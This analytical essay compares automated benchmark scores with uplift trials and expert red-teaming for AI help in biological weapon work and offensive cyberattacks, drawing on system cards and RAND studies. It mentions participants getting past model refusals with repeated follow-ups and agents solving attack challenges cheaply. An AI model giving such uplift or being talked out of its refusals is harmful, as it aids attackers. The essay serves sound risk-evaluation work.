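Novices' lack of manual skill may explain the gap between the scores and the trial. A model can describe sterile technique, but a person still has to keep the cells free of contamination. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach such skills better than text.

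The results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. If poor manual skill were the whole explanation, models would probably have helped more with cloning than with cell culture. Cell culture depends heavily on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, yet models appeared to help with it more than with any other task, and more than half of the people without models also managed it. Cloning begins with a problem that can be solved at a computer, and the planners had assumed that models would raise success there by 27 percentage points, but the group with models did slightly worse than the group without.

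Another possibility is that the models could have given good advice but novices failed to draw it out or recognise it. Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person over the trial, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of cells or equipment might have shown the model what a beginner couldn't describe. However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

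This last finding is weak evidence against the explanation. The estimated effect of heavier use was positive (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). People also chose how much to use the model, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from asking. The number of tokens also doesn't measure the quality of the questions.

The third explanation is that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but that for cloning the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How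 AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Participants with models seem to have noticed that the models weren't helping much. Between the second and eighth weeks, they became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the loss of confidence probably wasn't just a reaction to a hard task.

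### A second look at the transcripts

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial that makes the case for wrong advice as an explanation much stronger. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what each participant had done, and read the conversations with the models. They began with the part of the cloning task that requires no laboratory work, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A model given enough information should be able to help with these choices, which are recorded in the participants' notebooks.

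In the original analysis, requesting the correct materials looked easy. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, 56 requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make both correct DNA products. Most of the failures therefore seemed to have happened at the bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked up which pieces each person had used in their last attempt, before they gave up or ran out of time. The next table shows how far the 77 people in the group with models got by this count.

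| Furthest point in the cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong joining method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56). Nearly half of the 65 people who failed had gone wrong on a choice they could have made correctly at a desk.

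Rodriguez and colleagues point out that some of the 31 people with the wrong pieces or method might have failed at the bench anyway. With better advice, their success rate would probably have been lower than the 41% among people who chose correctly, who may have been more careful or capable in general. And 17 people failed despite having a workable plan, so good advice at this one step would not have been enough for everyone.

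These counts also cover only the group with models, so they show where people went wrong but not how often the models made things worse than an internet search would have. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning, so people without models must have either found other ways to reach the right answer about as often or done better at the bench. Applying the same count to their notebooks would help separate these possibilities.

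Even with these limits, the reanalysis changes what we can conclude about benchmarks from the trial. Many participants failed at a problem about DNA sequences that was fairly close to what some benchmarks test. Their poor results therefore didn't come only from difficulty putting knowledge into practice, as it had seemed. Hong and colleagues had used a set of cloning problems to choose the models, but good scores on such problems didn't guarantee that a model would solve one correctly when a beginner described it in a conversation.

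It is hard to separate the effects of novices' poor questions from those of the models' wrong answers. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models do. A benchmark question contains all the information needed to answer it, but a beginner may leave out the sequence of one of the pieces or ask about a method without mentioning the goal. A model that asks for the missing information could give far more uplift than one that guesses, even if both have the same benchmark score.

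Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that did the most damage in the trial, and they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but the correct answers to the old questions again come from models working alone, so they don't show how many more people would succeed in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the best evidence on laboratory work still concerns older, less capable models.

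The best cut-off for a screen depends on which explanation is right. If manual skill is the main limit, a cut-off that sends many models to expensive assessments will keep producing false positives as scores rise. If wrong advice is the main limit, the gap between scores and laboratory results could shrink within a model generation or two, and an evaluator who had relaxed the cut-off because of the 2025 result would start to miss dangerous models.

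### How much protection inexperience gives

Many people took the trial's null result as a sign that a lack of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down or teach, still protects against biological misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this protection is weaker than it sounds. They write for SecureBio, as do most of the team behind the reanalysis, and they draw on the essay contributors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

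Jia and colleagues mainly object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that pipetting and sterile work take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in the right order, or to recognise common problems such as contamination, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that diagnosing such failures is a real barrier to a novice. But they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so the difficulty of acquiring expert judgement may be falsely reassuring.

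They support this by noting how many people learn laboratory work. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories and at home. Training materials are easy to find, and many procedures still work despite a fair number of mistakes.

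These figures show that laboratory skills are common. They are weaker evidence on whether someone can learn those skills alone and in secret, since students normally have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who can spot a mistake. The amateurs are a closer comparison, but those who succeed are more visible than those who give up.

The Active Site trial partly tests the claim that beginners can learn basic techniques in weeks, because its participants worked without teaching. In the internet group, 78% eventually met the full standard for pipetting and 55% succeeded at cell culture, which fits the claim. Far fewer succeeded at cloning or virus production. But the trial's 39 four-hour sessions total 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and Jia and colleagues allow weeks to months for learning to run a procedure. A determined person could practise for longer than the trial lasted.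 On the other hand, the trial supplied a laboratory and left out the work of obtaining materials, so a real beginner might succeed less often than its participants did.

Models may be most useful for the skills at the slow end of this scale. According to Hindustan Times, a textbook alone can't teach someone why an experiment failed or how to fix it. It also reports that the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the troubleshooting questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the expert baseline. It would be worrying if a model could supply the troubleshooting and a few months of practice could supply the manual skill. But the mid-2025 models also scored well on that test, and participants in the trial got no clear benefit from them on the harder tasks. Jia and colleagues leave for a later essay the question of how AI changes these barriers.

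The dispute so far concerns beginners, but some of the danger may come from people who already have training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines. Hong and colleagues make a related point when they compare their trial with demonstrations in which AI helped trained researchers. Experts can ask precise questions and reject bad answers, which novices seem to have found difficult.

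If this is right, a novice trial could find little uplift from a model that would considerably help an expert. Evaluators who treated the trial as decisive would record that model as safe and mistake the screen's correct flag for a false positive. The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts, and that an expert may be able to do serious harm without a model's help. Which group matters more depends on whether one worries more about the number of attackers or their capability.

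A small trial with experts would be harder to interpret, because experts differ so much in what they already know. Random assignment would deal with this if there were enough participants, but 150 virologists are harder to recruit than 150 undergraduates. Doctoral students might be a practical compromise, and Active Site mentions them as a possible group for future trials.

### When a robot does the bench work

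In one laboratory experiment, a model did better than expected from its automated test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agentic task called Liquid Handling Robot, in which a model writes a script to make a machine join pieces of DNA by moving small volumes of liquid. In the automated version no liquid moves, and a program checks the script against a list of criteria. A full score means that the script meets all of them (SecureBio, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*).

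The eight models that Liu and colleagues tested scored between 0.51 and 1.00 on this task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20, working for up to five hours without AI assistance. They would probably have scored higher with their usual tools, since the task required them to write code and some of their errors were programming errors.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a good script would also work in a laboratory, using a real robot and OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person gave the model the manufacturer's instructions for a commercial kit and photographs of the robot's deck, and told it where the materials were. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. If the script failed to run, the person copied the error message back to the model and asked for a correction, but did not edit the code. Once a script ran, the robot carried it out. All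 three attempts produced the correct DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

Liu and colleagues report that this success rate was higher than in their simulated tests. They suspect that the model didn't always check its work in simulation, even though it had software for doing so. In the laboratory, a script with an error didn't run, the person reported the error, and the model usually needed only one further attempt to fix it. Most of the errors were small, such as the wrong name for a piece of equipment, so an automated test could have given the model a low mark for a mistake it was able to correct at once.

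Three successes are too few to establish a high success rate. A model that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Liu and colleagues also give no simulated score for o4-mini-high, so the size of the gap between its simulated and laboratory results is unknown. The two settings differed in more than their error messages. The laboratory team used a newer robot than the simulated task did, and supplied the kit's instructions and the photographs, any of which might have made the work easier.

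Participants in the novice trial also had access to o4-mini, but only 16% of the group with models completed the cloning task, while the robot joined its pieces of DNA every time. The robot avoided the errors of unsteady hands, and the person assisting it gave the model complete and accurate information. The kit also removed the need to choose among many pieces of DNA, a step where many novices had gone wrong. The two success rates don't measure the same thing, because the cloning task had further stages and stricter requirements. But the comparison suggests that how much a model helps depends a good deal on the setting, which a single benchmark score can't reflect.

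The robot experiment suggests that a screen based on simulation could miss a dangerous model, which is a more dangerous error than flagging a harmless one. Copying an error message requires no knowledge of biology, so almost anyone could have provided the help that seems to have made the difference. A model that fell just below a cut-off in simulation might do much better with a person passing messages back and forth. Liu and colleagues did not find such a case. They had picked o4-mini-high partly for its high performance on the simulated task, so a screen would presumably have flagged it. They would have to repeat the experiment with a model that scored poorly to learn whether a screen can miss one that succeeds in the laboratory.

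## Models that had both kinds of biology test in developers' reports

Participants in the independent trials could switch between models, so nobody can match the results to a single model's score. Developers sometimes run trials in which each group has only one model. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and usually also gives its automated scores.

Most of the public pairs of results from the two kinds of test come from Anthropic. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial at Anthropic but none at DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. It apparently leaves out older models, since OpenAI had already run a trial with GPT-4. Anthropic says it runs trials because a quiz can't show whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice.

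### Six Claude models in two kinds of trial

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) reports a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Sonnet 3.7, an older model, had an uplift of 1.53 times in the previous round, after Deloitte updated the marking scheme.

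In a trial described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), people with PhD-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Graders scored each protocol and counted critical failures (errors that would make the whole procedure fail) at 18 points. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) reports a similar trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons or defence.

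The table lists the results beside three automated scores. In the two long-form virology tasks, which are automated and agentic, a model uses software to help it plan a long piece of laboratory work. The expert baseline on the Virology Capabilities Test is 22.1%.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test (%) | Long-form virology, task 1 | Long-form virology, task 2 | Uplift, weapon-planning trial | Uplift, PhD-level trial | Critical failures (of 18), PhD-level trial |
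|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | above 22.1 | below 0.55 | below 0.635 | 1.53 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Sonnet 4 | above 22.1, below Sonnet 3.7 | 0.55 | 0.635 | 1.70 | – | – |
| Opus 4 | above Sonnet 3.7 | 0.83 | 0.720 | 2.53 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 47.7 | 0.845 | 0.912 | – | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 48.3 | 0.79 | 0.91 | – | – | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.4 | 0.81 | 0.94 | – | – | 4.3 |

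Automated scores rose from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, while the headline uplift in each model's card fell from 2.53 to 1.97. But these uplift figures come from different trials. In the PhD-level trial, Opus 4 gave an uplift of 1.82, slightly below Opus 4.5's 1.97.

Even this comparison is rough. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days and the Opus 4 groups had two, so Anthropic compared each model with the internet group from its own trial. The published ratios imply that the internet group scored about 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial and 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. Opus 4.5 raised scores by about 33 percentage points and Opus 4 by about 22, a wider gap than the ratios suggest.

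Only 28 of the 33 submissions in the Mythos Preview trial came from people: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and six with only the internet. The model produced the other five on its own. Secondary summaries give an average score of 0.64 for people using Mythos Preview, but they differ on the internet-only group. One gives 0.37 and another, hugobowne's *Section 2*, gives 0.27, so the uplift would be about 1.7 times with the first figure and 2.4 times with the second. The critical failure figures are a firmer basis for comparison because Anthropic states them directly, though its figure for Opus 4.5 is 5.6 in this card and 5.8 in the earlier one.

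### Whether the two orders match

In the weapon-planning trial, Opus 4 gave the most uplift, followed by Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 3.7. The models rank in the same order on both long-form virology tasks and on three of the four LAB-Bench parts that Anthropic uses. Sonnet 4 comes last on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a set of "creative biology" questions, which cover the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms, though the three creative biology scores are close (0.45, 0.41 and 0.37).

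The virology test and the trial rank these two models in opposite orders, but that is a poor reason to fault the test, because the trial barely separates them. If the internet group had scored 25% in both rounds, the gap between uplifts of 1.70 and 1.53 would be about four percentage points, while Anthropic reports a spread of 11 to 13 points around each group's average. The Sonnet 4 group also used an early version of the model that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released.

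Five models have results from the PhD-level trials. Their ranking by critical failures matches their ranking on the Virology Capabilities Test, except that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 swap places. If the test and the trials were unrelated, the rankings would agree at least this closely in 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4% of the time.

The five models rank in the same order on the Virology Capabilities Test as they do by release date, so release date predicts the trial results as well as the test does. With five models from one family, we can't tell whether the virology questions measure anything more specific than general progress.

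The first long-form task predicts the trial results less well than the models' release dates do. It puts Opus 4 (0.83) above Mythos Preview (0.81), although people using Opus 4 made almost twice as many critical failures. Sonnet 4.5, which has no trial result in these cards, scored 0.89, higher than any model in the table. The Opus 4.5 card says that Opus 4.5 beat this score with 0.845, but 0.845 is lower than 0.89, so the claim can't be right for the first task. Scores on this task no longer appear to reflect differences between the leading models. The second task ranks the models in the same order as the trials, except that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 score too close together to separate.

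The Mythos Preview card also reports a second trial, in which ten biologists with PhDs had up to 16 hours to use the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts found the results consistent with those of earlier models. A rise from 48.3% to 57.4% on the virology test therefore predicted the model's clear advance in the first trial but not the result of the second.

Another reason not to rely on these comparisons is that automated scores and trial results often come from different versions of a model. For Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the highest automated score from several versions but ran the trials on an earlier one, because trials take longer. Anthropic says that automated scores gave it confidence that the versions were equivalent. They may be, but inferring this from the scores assumes that scores track the capability of interest, which is what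 the comparison should test.

Deloitte also contributed to both kinds of test. It helped develop the long-form tasks, designed the marking scheme for the PhD-level trial and supplied red-teamers for Opus 4. If its specialists were wrong about what makes biological work difficult, the results of the tasks, the trial and the red-teaming could all be wrong in the same way.

All six models scored above the expert baseline on the virology test, so a cut-off at that baseline would have flagged all of them. The table may show whether higher scores go with more uplift among capable models, but not what happens below the cut-off. Other developers' low-scoring models might behave quite differently from an early Claude.

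The Mythos Preview trial suggests that having a model do the trial's task alone would make a better cheap test. In five solo runs, the model worked with software tools on the same task as the human participants and averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for people using it. All five runs scored at least as well as the median participant. The evidence is only five runs of one model, but evaluators could repeat the exercise with weaker models for much less than the cost of a trial.

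### What the expert red-teamers judged

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with and without safeguards. They then reported on whether releasing them without stricter protections would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in some parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. Both new models still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

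Two of Anthropic's cheaper tests would not have shown this difference. One consists of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic set its threshold of concern at beating experts on 27 of them. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat experts on 17, and Sonnet 3.7 did so on 18. An evaluator who relied on these questions would have judged Opus 4 to be well below the threshold and slightly less capable than its predecessor. Experts marked the answers, however, so the test wasn't fully automated, and Anthropic considered the marking unreliable.

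The other test is the selection from LAB-Bench, which a program does mark. Anthropic's threshold requires a model to match humans on all four parts. Opus 4 did so on three but fell well short at interpreting scientific figures, and so missed the threshold. Opus 4.5 beat the human baseline on the other three parts but also fell short on figures, even with a tool for enlarging parts of an image. Used as a screen, this rule would have cleared both models because they fell short on a skill that many steps in biology don't require.

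These are the closest things to false negatives in Anthropic's cards, but they count as misses only if the red-teamers' concern about Opus 4 was correct. Anthropic also didn't rely on either test alone, and the Virology Capabilities Test and the first long-form task both flagged Opus 4. The example is mainly evidence against requiring a model to pass every part of a test before flagging it.

Red-teaming of Opus 4.5 also found a change that barely showed in the automated scores. One specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days. Unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that the specialist considered credible for enhanced biological threats. Its score on the automated creative-biology questions was 0.524, up from 0.488 for the two previous models. Anthropic called the specialist's finding a preliminary warning sign, which seems fair because it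 was one person's opinion and a second expert might have been less impressed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model, with at least two or three days of red-teaming.

Anthropic used a more systematic method for Mythos Preview. More than a dozen experts, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, rated how much the model helped on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model gave specific information that would save an expert meaningful time, a 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 was like consulting a world leader. The median rating was 2. Two biology experts gave a 3 and nobody gave a 4.

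These ratings are less alarming than the automated scores. Mythos Preview scored about 2.6 times the expert baseline on the virology test. On a sequence-design task from the company Dyno Therapeutics, the model's average result beat at least three quarters of 57 human specialists. The experts agreed that it could compress weeks of reading into one session. But they found that it tended to choose complicated approaches over simple ones, stated guesses as confidently as established facts, and elaborated on flawed ideas without challenging them. Tests with fixed answer keys rarely measure whether a model can tell a user that the whole plan is bad.

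Expert judgement has its own weaknesses. Several red-teamers thought that Mythos Preview was most helpful in the areas they knew least about, but one pointed out that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. In that case, experts would overrate the model in the areas where they most needed its help.

The number of experts can also be small. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on the later Mythos 5.1, estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with three assessing chemical weapons. The reviewers agree with Anthropic's conclusion but object that it depends heavily on a few subjective opinions and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of them.

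### Amazon and Google

In 2025, Amazon assessed its Nova Premier model with automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies, and concluded that the model was safe to release. Gupta and colleagues didn't name the model they tested in Amazon's larger trial, so its uplift figure can't be added to that assessment.

Of the trial's 527 participants, 139 worked on biology. Specialists rated 19% of the biology plans written with the model as at least expert-level, above the 10% that Gupta and colleagues had set as a warning threshold, but the trial found material uplift only in the radiological domain. A simple automated check, which looked for instructional and scientific keywords in the conversations, returned 96% or more in all four domains, so it couldn't distinguish the radiological domain from the other three.

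The finding of no material uplift in biology also reflects a strict rule. To count as providing material uplift, the model had to improve both new plans and existing ones, each by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. A model that helped people considerably with only one kind of planning would not meet this standard, though some evaluators might call it dangerous.

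Google's reports are harder to use. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro often describes a test without giving the result. An automated score and a human assessment can't go into a table of pairs unless the results of both are published.

### The expert baseline as a cut-off

Anthropic's earlier cards divide tests into those that can "rule out" a dangerous capability and those that can "rule in" one. Anthropic treats a score below the cut-off on a rule-out test as good evidence that the model lacks the capability. The cut-off for the Virology Capabilities Test was the expert average of 22.1%, on the reasoning that a model that knows less than a specialist probably can't replace one.

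This stopped being useful once models outscored the specialists. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models were mostly below expert baselines on multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 but rapidly overtook them on most of the public ones. Anthropic's Opus 4 card already described the virology test as saturated, because even Sonnet 3.7 had outscored the experts. The Mythos Preview card leaves out tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated and puts less weight on the terms "rule in" and "rule out".

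Cut-offs for the trials have also changed. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic registered that an uplift above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures would count as an important signal. Opus 4.5 met neither condition, with an uplift of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical failures. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the second condition, but by then Anthropic had set the cut-off for a notable result at fewer than 1.8.

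The stricter threshold can be defended, because one critical failure is enough to ruin the procedure and the task concerns a published method. Anthropic had also called the original thresholds highly conservative and warned that it might revise them. Still, the same trial result would be positive under one threshold and negative under the other, which would change any error rate calculated for a screen.

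### GPT-5.3-Codex and ProtocolQA

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, reportedly scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, about ten points below the expert baseline of 54%. Under the expert-baseline rule, that score is evidence that the model is safe. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as High in biology, the level at which its framework requires stronger safeguards, as it had done with its other recent models.

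Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. GPT-5.3-Codex probably took the harder, open-ended version that McCaslin and colleagues describe, because the baseline for its test was as low as 54%. Its score therefore doesn't show that it knew only half as much about laboratory protocols as Opus 4.5.

A screen that used only ProtocolQA would have cleared the model, which would have been a false negative if OpenAI was right about the model and the correct result if OpenAI was being overcautious. The classification doesn't establish which is true, because it isn't the result of an uplift trial. But OpenAI didn't regard a score below the experts on one test as enough to clear a model. That is sensible when a model might be weak at troubleshooting protocols but strong at other parts of the work.

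### Why a precautionary classification is not proof of danger

Developers classify a model as high-risk when they can't show that it is safe, a much lower bar than showing that it is dangerous. For example, Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 threshold to rule out danger and applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

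The trial also couldn't have shown a fivefold uplift, the upper mark. The internet group scored 25%, so even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. The trial could only support a decision to release a model with ordinary safeguards or leave Anthropic in doubt.

Caution makes sense here, because unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a biological attack. But the resulting classification can mislead anyone who uses it to check an automated screen. If Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex count as dangerous because their developers took precautions, any test that cleared them will be counted as wrong, even though nobody confirmed the danger. Developers also consider automated scores when they classify a model, so a test that contributed to the classification will seem to predict it.

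Precautions can also reduce a developer's incentive to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it may go into less detail on that question when it already has the safeguards the threshold calls for. In the same card, it says it is hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview passes CB-1, its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied the protections anyway. This is a reasonable way to run a release, but it leaves researchers without a firm result to compare with the benchmark score.

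A decision that a model falls below a threshold doesn't prove that the model is safe either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, the threshold for helping expert teams develop new weapons far more destructive than those of the past. Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. It also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called that decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and concluded that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

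## Cyber task scores against uplift trials, expert red-teaming and live networks

In cybersecurity, evaluators can check automated benchmark scores against long simulations, real networks, known attacks and trials with people. Each kind of comparison covers only a few models.

Knowledge questions, the cheapest tests, have been a poor guide to hacking ability. *SECURE* (2024), a collection of security questions, had seven doctoral students and seven industry professionals answer 75 of them. They averaged 77%, 78% and 68% on three parts of the test, and language models beat them on all three. The students also outscored the professionals, by 77.3% to 72.2%. With 14 people that gap may be chance, and even a real gap would not show that the students were better hackers. A cut-off at the human average would have flagged leading models in 2024, when at least one large model could hardly hack.

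*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) separately tests whether models know the technical facts behind hacking exercises and whether they can choose and apply the right fact in a given scenario. A multiple-choice test mostly measures whether models know the facts.

### A 2024 model with both kinds of result

Meta's Llama 3 405B is an early example of a model tested with both automated cyber benchmarks and a human trial. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them specialists in attacking computer systems and half technical staff with no security background. Each person spent an hour on one hacking exercise without a language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted the phases people completed in each exercise.

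With the model, the novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished either exercise.

Everyone did the exercise without the model first, so these small differences are hard to interpret. People may have done better the second time because they had just practised, or worse because, as Wan and colleagues mention, some sessions ran into scheduled meetings. Giving half the volunteers the model first would have dealt with both problems. The results also varied so much between people that only a large effect would have been detectable.

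The automated results were weak too. In 85 autonomous attack runs against a simulated victim machine, Llama 3 models identified the services running on it, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reports that Llama 3 did no better on capture-the-flag tests than ordinary security tools.

A screen based on these tasks would have cleared the model, and the trial produced no clear evidence against that decision. But this is one case of agreement about a weak model, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit to novices. A screen that compared models with each other might have flagged the model instead, because Llama 3 405B outscored all the other models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo, at exploiting small practice programs.

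Wan and colleagues also compared automated grades with human ones. Models tried to deceive a simulated victim in conversation, and another language model graded how persuasive they were. Four people then graded a sample of the conversations from five models without knowing which model had produced each one. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 0.89, so the grading model was a reasonable substitute for a human grader. But the victim was also a language model, so neither set of grades measures how many real people would have been fooled.

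### Trials with the models of 2025

Few controlled trials of cyber uplift are public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned one of the larger ones from RAND, the research institute that ran the early trial of biological attack plans. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each from beginning to end, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them had AI models, which included GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

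The models made little clear difference to how many people completed an attack. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without a model, so those exercises could hardly have shown uplift in completion. On the easiest exercise, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through basic skills, motivation or both. The Active Site trial in biology found similar early progress without many more finished tasks.

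An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but Aguirre and colleagues describe their uplift estimates as generally not significant, which is unsurprising with such small groups. If half the participants were novices, each novice group had about 40 people. With completion rates near 50%, the gap between groups would need to be about 22 points to reach the usual threshold for significance.

People in the trial who could consult models for hours rarely got through a difficult attack, so the models' automated scores seem at first to overstate the danger. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for two of the trial's models on Cybench, a collection of professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 45.9% of the tasks by itself and Opus 4.1 solved 38%. Refusals explain some of the gap between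 these scores and the trial's results. Half of the participants with models had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, without the human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents ran Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write and execute commands. They solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process got stuck.

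The models were newer than those in the trial, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person through a chat window. Running GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 as an agent on the same challenges would help separate the effects of these two changes. If the change from chatbot to agent accounts for most of the improvement, the trial understated the danger of the 2025 models, and their solo scores on Cybench were a better guide than the trial.

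At least one of the agents' solutions was not an independent success. Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one model used progress another model had left behind on a target, which saved it time and money. Even so, a developer would be unwise to cite the 2025 trial as evidence that a model with similar scores is safe, because an attacker can run the model as an agent.

This also matters for developers behind the leaders. AISI reported in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so if that lag holds, open models would reach its level later that year.

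### Who gains most from a model

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied smaller tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically try. "Script kiddie" is slang for someone who attacks computers with code that other people wrote. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, either with code written by mid-2025 models or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks.

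A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance (confidence interval 46% to 72%) that a person with the code would do better than a person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The study had many attempts but only eight tasks, so it is better evidence about those tasks than about hacking in general.

The experiment found a benefit partly because it counted steps. RAND's headline result counted completed attacks, so a person who got one step further but still failed added nothing to it. Whether a screen has missed a dangerous model can therefore depend on whether an evaluator looks at steps or completed attacks.

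Che and colleagues also ran automated tests on ten models. Most of the models wrote working code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the most ready-to-use code. But the estimate of 0.88 steps comes from comparing people with and without AI-written code, so it doesn't show whether the models that scored best in the automated tests also helped people most.

In this experiment, the weakest participants gained the most. Among people who did tasks under both conditions, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. RAND's estimates also suggest that novices gain more, but the difference is not statistically significant.

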